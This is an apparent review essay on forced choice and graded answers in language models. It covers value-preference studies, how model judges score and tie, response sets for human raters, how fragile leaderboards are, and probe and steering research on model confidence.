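| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
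| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row suggests that the forced answers had mixed firm preferences with much weaker ones. Once a model could set the weak comparisons aside, the rest better predicted its choices in the dilemmas. Agreement was also higher in more capable models in this condition (a correlation of 0.58), but no such pattern appeared when both sides were forced. However, only 16 models had a capability score, and a second measure of correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

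The collapse in the third row doesn't necessarily mean that the models' values in the dilemmas contradicted their stated values. If a model gives a neutral answer to 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so few choices will be mostly noise, so we shouldn't expect it to correlate with the stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition and recommend measuring neutrality directly instead of discarding it.

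Models also differed in how often they chose the new options, such as "depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers in nearly every case.

### Invented preferences or weak ones?

Khan and colleagues' interpretation is that forced choice can create the preferences it records. Alternatively, the preferences may exist but be weak, and a neutral option lets the model avoid stating them. These explanations can be compared on the questions where a model picks the neutral option when it is offered. If forced choice creates the preferences, the model's forced answers to those questions should change with the order or wording, and they should not predict what it does elsewhere. If the preferences are weak but real, the answers should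 be fairly stable and should predict other choices to some extent.

Models certainly do evade questions. In Zyskind's study of research novelty, GPT-6 Astra gave a correct judgement when forced to choose between "yes" and "no", though this judgement had been mostly hidden in its ordinary answers. But that study had a right answer to compare with, and there is none for a question about the relative worth of privacy and truthfulness.

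The evidence on values is mixed. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found is evidence against the values being purely invented, and so is the country ranking that held when the order changed. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But a question about saving only one painting still calls for a single answer, so it doesn't test what models do when they can decline to choose.

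Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Agreement with the dilemmas rose when the models could leave out weak comparisons, so the forced answers to those comparisons must have predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas less well than the other answers did. They may still have done better than chance. One could test this by forcing an answer only on the pairs where a model says "depends" and checking whether it predicts the model's choices in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

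### Making one option better

Another test is to change the content of the options and see whether the model's choices change accordingly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They varied the intensity or quality of one property and kept the number of items the same. For example, a poor generator might become an excellent one.

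The researchers compared every rung of each ladder with 30 fixed statements about other matters, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the order reversed. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model chose the outcome as the outcome improved from rung 1 to rung 7. A curve passed if it never fell, so one that dropped from 50% on rung 4 to 48% on rung 5 failed.

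The share of curves that passed averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed.

The forced choices still contained a good deal of information. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used the rung to predict held-out choices. Its average AUROC was 0.918, which fell to 0.664 when they shuffled the rungs. Large improvements usually moved the choices in the right direction, but small ones often did not.

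The pass rate overstates the disorder in some ways, because a single small dip is enough to fail a curve that otherwise rises steadily. If a model's true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 50% to 60% between two rungs, and each rung has 20 independent answers, the observed share would still fall about one time in five by chance. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should have reduced this noise by making repeated answers more alike, but each curve had six steps between rungs where a dip could occur.

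A model can also pass the test by ignoring the changes. If it never chooses the outcome on any rung, its curve is flat, which counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat. A separate test found a statistically significant upward trend in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any configuration. The GLM-4.5 base model had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its curves. A flat curve can also be sensible, for example when even the best version of the outcome is worse than the alternative, so the pass rate alone can't distinguish firm values from insensitivity.

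Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model with or without reasoning, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale. But smaller models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

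Forced choices seem to reflect real differences when the options are far apart and to become unreliable when they are close, so these results fit neither reading completely. Ajayi and colleagues did not offer a neutral option, so it is unclear whether the dips occurred on comparisons a model would have called equal. If they did, "equal" would be the more accurate answer in those cases, because a forced choice would add a distinction the model can't reliably make.

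### When more than one rating is right

Forced choice also affects human answers, which matters when a model is judged against people's ratings. To choose a model judge, developers usually collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one "correct" label, and pick the judge that matches those labels most often.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that one person may find more than one rating reasonable. A rater deciding whether a comment is toxic may think it is if the writer was serious but not if the writer was joking. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater has a single answer and the answers conflict. The researchers propose collecting a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

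In a hypothetical example, 100 raters judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 40 think only "no" is, and 30 think both are. In a forced choice, the last 30 have to pick one. If they split evenly, 45 raters in total answer "yes". If they all answer "no" to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, the total is 30, and if they all answer "yes" out of caution, it is 60. The majority label is "no" in the first two cases and "yes" in the third, although the raters' views of the comment are the same in all three.

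Nobody can reverse this process by looking at the forced answers. In the example, the share of "yes" answers is

share of "yes" = share who accept only "yes" + f × share who accept both

where f is the fraction of undecided raters who pick "yes". If 45% answer "yes", perhaps 30% accept only "yes" and half of another 30% picked it. Or perhaps 45% accept only "yes" and nobody was undecided. Collecting more ratings would make the 45% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

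Keeping the full split of votes instead of the majority label gives a graded result, but it doesn't help enough because the split mixes the raters' views with how they tend to answer when unsure. A model judge's probability of answering "yes" has the same ambiguity when "yes" and "no" are its only options.

The distortion can make developers choose the wrong judge. Suppose human raters answer "no" when in doubt, and there are two candidate judges, each of which rates the comment many times:

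| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Forced "yes" answers | Finds "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A (answers "yes" when in doubt) | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B (never in doubt) | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A interprets the comment exactly as people do, but its forced answers differ from theirs because it resolves doubt the other way. The usual check would select Judge B because its forced answers match people's perfectly, even though it misses every case in which both answers are reasonable.

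Suppose a website hides any comment if at least half of raters think it could reasonably be called toxic. It should hide this one, since 60% of people find "yes" reasonable in the human response sets. Judge A would hide it and Judge B would leave it up. Another website might hide only comments that nobody could reasonably call harmless. Response sets let each site apply its own rule, so the decision doesn't depend on the raters' habits as it does with forced choices. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian needed a probability instead of a verdict for much the same reason.

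In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues compared judges chosen with forced ratings to judges chosen with response sets. In the worst case, the judges chosen with forced ratings performed 31% worse. That figure depends on treating response sets as the right standard for a judge's performance. A company that will always need a single label, and is happy with how its raters resolve doubt, has less reason to accept that standard. But it would need to know that its judge resolves doubt in the same way as its raters, and forced ratings can't show that.

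Response sets share a weakness with "depends", because a rater who doesn't want to think hard can mark every option. Unlike "depends", though, they record which options the rater has ruled out. On a five-point scale, a rater who marks 3 and 4 has ruled out 1, 2 and 5.

Guerdan and colleagues also prove that, under their model of how people rate, forced choices lose no information if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. A yes-or-no question needs only a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale would need 31 options, so response sets are more practical there.

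Explaining when to use an answer option matters as much as offering it. In Xu's fact-checking test, models that had the label "conflicting" but no explanation of it still took a side on most of the conflicting claims. If the instructions don't define "maybe", a rater has to guess whether it means "both are reasonable", "I can't tell" or "slightly toxic", and anyone reading the label has to guess which one the rater meant.

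## Experiments with models as graders: scores, ties and rankings

A model judge commonly scores one answer at a time, scores two answers shown together, or picks the better of two. When two answers appear together, developers usually ask twice with the order swapped, because many judges favour an answer for its position.

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 spreads its probability over the tokens "1" to "5". This spread is its *judgement distribution*. Software can report the most probable score, which is what greedy decoding outputs, or it can multiply each score by its probability and add up the results to get the mean. Suppose a judge scores two answers:

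| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Top score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Answer B | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |

The most probable score is 4 for both answers, but the judge's probabilities clearly favour B, whose mean score is 0.8 higher. If the software drew each answer's score at random from those probabilities, B would win 64% of the time, the two would tie 36% of the time, and A would never win.

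### The mean against the top score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether that hidden preference is usually right. The tests covered four judges, all three formats and two benchmarks, MT-Bench and RewardBench, in which people had marked one of two answers as better. The mean was more accurate than the top score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The largest gains came when small judges picked a winner after reasoning. In that setting, Mistral 7B's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 51.5% to 73.5%. Using the mean also made most judges more accurate when they scored one answer at a time. The table shows accuracy in this format on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, with scores from 1 to 9 and ties counted as half right.

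| | Top score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning | Top score, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Ties account for nearly all of the gain in this format. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's top scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the better answer had the higher mean 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Replacing the half credit for a tie with these rates adds about 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the full gains of 4.0 and 7.1. On the other pairs, the top scores were about as accurate as the means.

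A finer scale helped little when the judge's most probable score was used. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20% and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama tied less often, but its accuracy barely changed. Rounding the mean score to the nearest whole number worked better. On the 99-point scale, this produced ties on only 3% of GPT-4o's pairs and 7% of Llama's, with accuracies of 86.5% and 78.5%. The finer scale probably did little for the most probable score because judges use the same few numbers repeatedly on a long scale, as models do when they state their confidence.

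Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict changes after the two responses are swapped. Suppose it gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first, and 45% when Y comes first. The two verdicts, "X" and "Y", cancel out, but the average probability for X is 67.5%. In one test, Llama could choose either response or a tie. Combining its two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before choosing gave 73.1%. However, the squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because averaging produced a firm winner in cases where the two verdicts disagreed. Reporting the average probability instead of a winner kept the accuracy and lowered the error to 0.222.

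Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that judges were slightly more accurate when they could not declare a tie. This is weak evidence against neutral options, because every pair in the accuracy tests had a clear human favourite, so "tie" could never be fully right.

Other judges and datasets show a similar advantage for the mean. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that mean scores matched human ratings better than top scores in most of their runs. When they trained a system to combine six small judges, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only the top scores as input and 0.310 with only the means. They also compared five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best in at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Developers therefore can't assume that a scale that works for one judge will suit another.

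The mean still discards information. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one judge puts all its probability on a score of 2, and another splits it evenly between 1 and 3. Both have a mean of 2, but only the second distribution suggests that the answer could be either poor or good.

Ties remain common in more recent judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports tie rates of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. It studies systems that generate several responses and keep the one the judge scores highest, so a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance. Rescaling the scores can't break the tie, because equal scores stay equal. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two gpt-oss judges used much of the range, while two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions a score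 near 10.

### Reasoning before the score

The table above also shows that reasoning often made the judges worse. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a short explanation before the score, the judgement distribution narrowed. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on the 9-point scale, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Taking the mean then made little difference, because nearly all the probability was on a single score. The mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two scoring formats.

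The score mostly reflects the one argument the judge has already written, as do other verdicts that follow written reasoning. Averaging scores from many separate explanations might recover the lost spread, but the study did not test this and used only one reasoning prompt for each format.

Reasoning did help the smaller judges when they had to pick a winner. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean, was 74.2% with reasoning and 68.6% without. Prometheus scored 69.7% with reasoning and 48.8% without, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, did slightly worse with reasoning, at 88.6% compared with 90.5% without. Comparing two long answers in a single step may be too hard for a small model, in which case the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of gradation.

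Tests on models trained to reason at length are more favourable. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had three small Qwen3 models pick winners with their "thinking" mode on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, from about 79% to 90%, but used 1.8 times as much compute. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. The model also kept the same verdict in 91% of cases when the order of the options changed, up from 83%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% accuracy on difficult chat and safety questions even with thinking.

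These results don't contradict the earlier ones, in which reasoning had already helped small judges pick winners. Jayarao and colleagues compared only verdicts, so their results don't show whether reasoning would still do better than a mean score taken without it.

*ThinkJev* (2026) describes a way to read the probabilities of the permitted options before and after a model thinks, for multiple-choice, yes/no and rating questions. Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.5% of these questions correctly after thinking, which fixed most of the errors in its direct answers. A system can accept the direct answer when the calibrated probabilities are decisive and have the model think only about the remaining questions.

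Seeing the reasoning behind someone else's answers can move a judge towards giving nearly all of them the same verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), judges marked factual answers as correct or incorrect, with and without the reasoning that produced them. On one set of questions, where only 23.2% of the answers were correct, seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 50% to 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%.

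### When scores and choices disagree

A judge may give two answers the same score and then prefer one of them in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, attribute such contradictions to information lost when the judge reports a whole number. Their theorem states that two judgement distributions can have the same most probable score but different means and levels of uncertainty. For example, one answer might get a 4 with certainty, and another a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.0 and 4.4.

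The theorem is correct, but it proves only that such pairs exist, not that they are common or that the difference in means reflects real quality. Other pairs have equal means as well, such as the certain 2 and the even split between 1 and 3. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the lost information matters.

The first repair in *TrustJudge* is to have the judge score on a 100-point scale, take the mean and convert it back to the original scale. The second replaces the usual method for direct comparisons, which is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities of "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" across both orders, matching each verdict to the answer it favors, and picks the outcome with the highest total. An alternative version uses the verdict from whichever order produces text that is more predictable to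 the judge.

The researchers counted two kinds of contradiction. One is a mismatch between two answers' scores and the direct comparison of those answers. The other is an inconsistent trio, such as when A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. The table gives the share of pairs with a mismatch and the share of five-answer sets with at least one inconsistent trio.

| | Scores against choices: before | After | Inconsistent sets of five: before | After |
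|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the improvement in the first two columns comes simply from using a mean. An older method that also weights scores by their probabilities had already lowered the figure to 15.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and 23.2% for GPT-4o.

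Some of the original contradictions are also milder than the word suggests. The count includes every pair with equal scores and a preferred answer, so a judge that gives both answers a 4 and then prefers B counts as inconsistent even if B is slightly better. The second measure counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. If A, B and C deserve 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4, a judge that calls any gap below 0.5 a tie will produce this pattern even though it ranks the answers consistently. Removing ties removes the pattern but doesn't necessarily make the judge's assessments better.

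Accuracy is the better test, and it improved less. In direct comparisons, agreement with the human-checked answers rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. For single scores on a 5-point scale, *TrustJudge*'s score was closer to the reference than the ordinary score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. The repairs break ties in the right direction somewhat more often than not, but they don't reliably make single scores more accurate.

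Wang, Song and colleagues also tried a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its scores and choices disagreed on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the original model. They suspect that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge, but they did not test this. One small model is also weak evidence about reasoning judges in general.

### Rating the same answer again

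If developers sample a judge's score instead of taking the most probable one, the judge's uncertainty will make its scores vary from run to run. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some small ones gave theirs 40% to 50% of the time.

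This is roughly what we would expect from a judge whose probability is spread over several ratings. With the earlier probabilities for answer A (40% for a 3 and 60% for a 4), a judge would repeat its most common rating about 64% of the time at that temperature. Greedy decoding would hide this variation, but the judge's probabilities would still be split between the two ratings.

The ratings were also bunched near the top. On a 10-point scale, two of the strongest judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the responses that GPT-4 had rejected. On a 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5% and scored it lower in 7.4%. With ten points, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The longer scale broke many ties, mostly in favor of the response GPT-4 preferred. If coin flips settled the ties on both scales, accuracy would be about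 71% with five points and 75% with ten.

Averaging repeated ratings approximates the mean without access to token probabilities. With ten ratings at a temperature of 1, the average for answer A would typically be within about 0.15 points of 3.6, close enough to separate it from B at 4.4. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 ratings per solution from each of two gpt-oss judges. Changing the prompt shifted these averages but barely changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9.

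Repetition removes only random variation. If a judge overrates long answers, its average over 64 runs will too. Using several different judges gives limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of their six judges. If the judges are equally accurate, averaging their scores would cut the variance of the error by about 19%, compared with 83% if their errors were independent.

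### One bit or a probability

When a judge answers a yes/no question, its probability of "yes" gives the whole judgement distribution. The verdict alone, which Gulati and Wunder call a "one-bit degradation" of that distribution, shows only whether the probability was above or below 50%.

The loss matters most when people can check only some of the answers. Suppose a judge marks 200 of 1,000 answers as wrong, and 100 of those 200 are actually wrong. A reviewer who has time to check 50 and picks them at random from the 200 would find about 25 errors. Now suppose the judge's probability of "yes" is below 5% for 50 of the answers, and 40 of these are wrong. A reviewer who starts with those 50 would find 40 errors in the same time. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this, because the reviewer uses only their order.

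That example shows what the probability could add, but Gulati and Wunder did not measure the actual gain because they left the bare verdict out of their main comparison, saying it has too many ties. They prove that AUROC gives equal weight to every review budget, from checking nothing to checking everything. A reviewer who can check only one answer in twenty may therefore find quite different numbers of errors using two signals with the same AUROC.

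Girrbach and colleagues asked judge models whether a response was good and tested the probability of "yes" as a quality score. For most judges, this score identified the better of two responses at least as well as a 10-point rating did. Prometheus was an exception because it did not follow the yes/no prompt. But the probability was a poor measure of a single response's quality because it was mostly close to 0 or 1. For example, a judge can assign 99.9% to one response and 99.5% to another, which ranks them correctly but gives almost no indication of how much they differ.

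### From slight preferences to a leaderboard

Many public rankings of language models come from large numbers of pairwise verdicts by people or model judges. Counting verdicts can give a different winner from adding up probabilities, because it gives a near-tie the same weight as a clear win. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts. On 60 of them it gives X a 55% chance of being better, and on the other 40 it gives X a 10% chance. If the judge always reports the likelier winner, X wins 60 to 40. But the average probability that X is better is 37%, so Y should lead 63 to 37 if the probabilities are calibrated.

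Sampling error is a separate problem, and it remains even if every verdict is sound. Suppose three models each face the same reference model on separate sets of 1,000 prompts:

| Place | Wins out of 1,000 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 520 | 52.0% |
| Second | 510 | 51.0% |
| Third | 504 | 50.4% |

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for each win rate and about 2.2 for the difference between two of them. All the gaps in the table are smaller than that, but a reader who sees only the ranks 1, 2 and 3 can't tell. With no other information, there is about a one-in-three chance that the second model is really better than the first. If 11 of the leader's wins had been losses, the second model would rank first. Each model would need about 20,000 comparisons for a one-point gap to be twice its standard error.

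Real leaderboards can be even closer at the top. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied sites that fit a *Bradley–Terry model* to the votes. This gives each language model a strength θ, chosen to fit the results as well as possible, and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

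The researchers searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, then recalculated the ranking without those votes to confirm the change.

| | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
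| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In historical data from Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 overtook another when two votes were removed. Both votes were losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

These are worst cases, because the method looks for the most influential votes instead of removing votes at random. The result for first place also reflects how close the two GPT-4 versions were more than the quality of the whole ranking. First place in a ranking of professional basketball teams similarly depended on 17 of 109,892 games. Still, when first place depends on two of 57,477 votes, the top models are tied, and a developer who advertises first place is misreporting that result.

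In this test, rankings from model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings from people. MT-Bench's rankings were the least fragile, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its carefully written questions and expert raters. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

Adding or altering votes can also change rankings. Huang and colleagues describe work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Chatbot Arena also reports ranks based on confidence intervals, but on some leaderboards, removing a small share of votes displaced even a model that was alone in first place by that method. As one remedy, Huang and colleagues propose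 asking voters how confident they are, so that a near-tie counts for less than a clear win.

### The case for whole-number scores

People can check whole-number scores against a rubric, an advantage that accuracy tests don't measure. A rubric can define a 4 as "accurate, with one minor omission", and a teacher or auditor can check whether an essay fits that description, but no rubric defines a score of 3.6. Clear criteria can also matter more than how the score is read. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, giving the 4-billion-parameter judge a detailed rubric for safety questions raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without the rubric.

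Taking the mean also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so that going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. That is hard to defend if a 1 means "dangerous" and a 2 means "unhelpful". The median, the score with half the probability on either side, needs only the order of the scores.

Many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities, and some provide them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may leave out part of a 100-point scale. A developer can sample several ratings instead, but ten ratings cost about ten times as much as one.

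Where the probability of each score is available, software can calculate the mean and round it to a whole number that fits the rubric, instead of reporting the most probable score. On the 9-point scale, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 85.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 75.0%. The unrounded means reached 88.0% and 79.3%, so a developer who wants a readable score can publish the rounded mean and use the unrounded one for ranking.

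## Studies of internal signals and training

Reading a judge's token probabilities instead of only its most likely score recovers some lost detail, but in many models those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Such a model may have no graded assessment of the evidence, or it may have one that its output doesn't reflect. Researchers have tried to find out which by studying models' internal calculations and by comparing models before and after training.

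### Probes and steering

At each layer, a model represents every token by a list of numbers called *activations*. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the list has several thousand entries. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, that researchers fit to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer will be right. If the formula also works on new questions, the activations contain that information. To test whether a signal affects the model's output, researchers use *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

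A probe's weights and the numbers added in steering each define a direction in the space of possible activations. The *cosine* of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often a model was right, then trained a probe to predict that share. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

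By steering Llama 3.1 8B along a confidence direction, Miao and Ungar could move its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%. They conclude that the models have good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence.

The cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the result shows only that the directions have no special alignment. Perpendicular directions can also carry related signals. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the accuracy probe used one while the confidence probe used the other. The directions would be perpendicular, but if the two activations usually rose and fell together, so would the probes' readings.

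### What a successful probe does not prove

An accuracy probe may have learned which questions are hard. Miao and Ungar recorded the activations before the model began its answer, so the probe's predictions could not have been based on a finished answer. A teacher could make similar predictions from the questions alone. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because the researchers, not the model, chose the probe's weights.

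Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe further problems with probes that sort statements into true and false. Researchers train these probes on facts that people have checked but the model may never have learned. The probe's score is often a distance from a dividing line, and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model's information is evenly balanced or that the probe can't detect it.

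A true-or-false probe also forces a choice, because it must label a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" true or false even though both names are invented. Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal for such statements, distinct from the signals for true and false ones. Common probes transferred poorly to new data, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

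### Does internal confidence affect decisions?

Better evidence that models use a graded signal comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each, then asked the same questions again and allowed it to abstain. They used its token probabilities from the first round to predict when it would abstain in the second.

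The raw probabilities were far too extreme, and the researchers had to divide the logits by 4.1 to make the probabilities match the model's accuracy. With two options, that would turn a probability of 99% into 75%. This rescaling cannot add information about a question, so the extreme probabilities must already have contained a graded signal.

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled confidence was about 77%. By the decision-threshold formula, someone who thought a wrong answer was about 3.3 times as bad as a right one was good would behave the same way. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, and ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The prompt told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, so 77% is not a fixed property of GPT-4o.

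The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could access. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. They had built the steering direction from questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and questions on which it was only slightly more probable. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

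A signal can guide decisions without being very accurate. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69.1% of those it answered when it could decline. It would probably have got about 60% of the declined questions right. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the model's token probabilities. This is evidence against the idea that models contain an accurate assessment that is lost only in the output.

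Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no answer. They measured the gap between the logit of the most likely token for starting an answer and that of the most likely token for starting a phrase such as "I don't know". On one unanswerable question, the gap in a small Qwen model was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the other. Across ten models, the gap was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The answering token was still the more probable one on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

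Nguyen and colleagues traced this gap to parts of the models and found that earlier layers tended to build up a preference for answering. Later layers shifted the models towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse that preference. A small classifier based on the activity of these parts was correct about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the gap alone. Some information about whether a question can be answered therefore seems to be lost before the output. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may partly rely on cues that the model itself never uses to determine whether to abstain.

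### How a model produces a confidence number

When asked how confident it is in an answer, a language model seems to retrieve an assessment it made while producing the answer, rather than make up a guess when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They copied the activations at the line break after one answer into the same place after a second, high-confidence answer. If the copied activations came from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence in the second answer, although the second question and answer had not changed. Copying activations from another high-confidence answer had no such effect. The assessment also contained information that the token probabilities did not.

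In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined two models with 3 billion parameters. They selected cases in which a model was confident in a wrong answer but became less confident when the researchers replaced that answer with the right one. Cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence scores over low ones. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important parts for one set of questions were also among the top ten for the two other sets.

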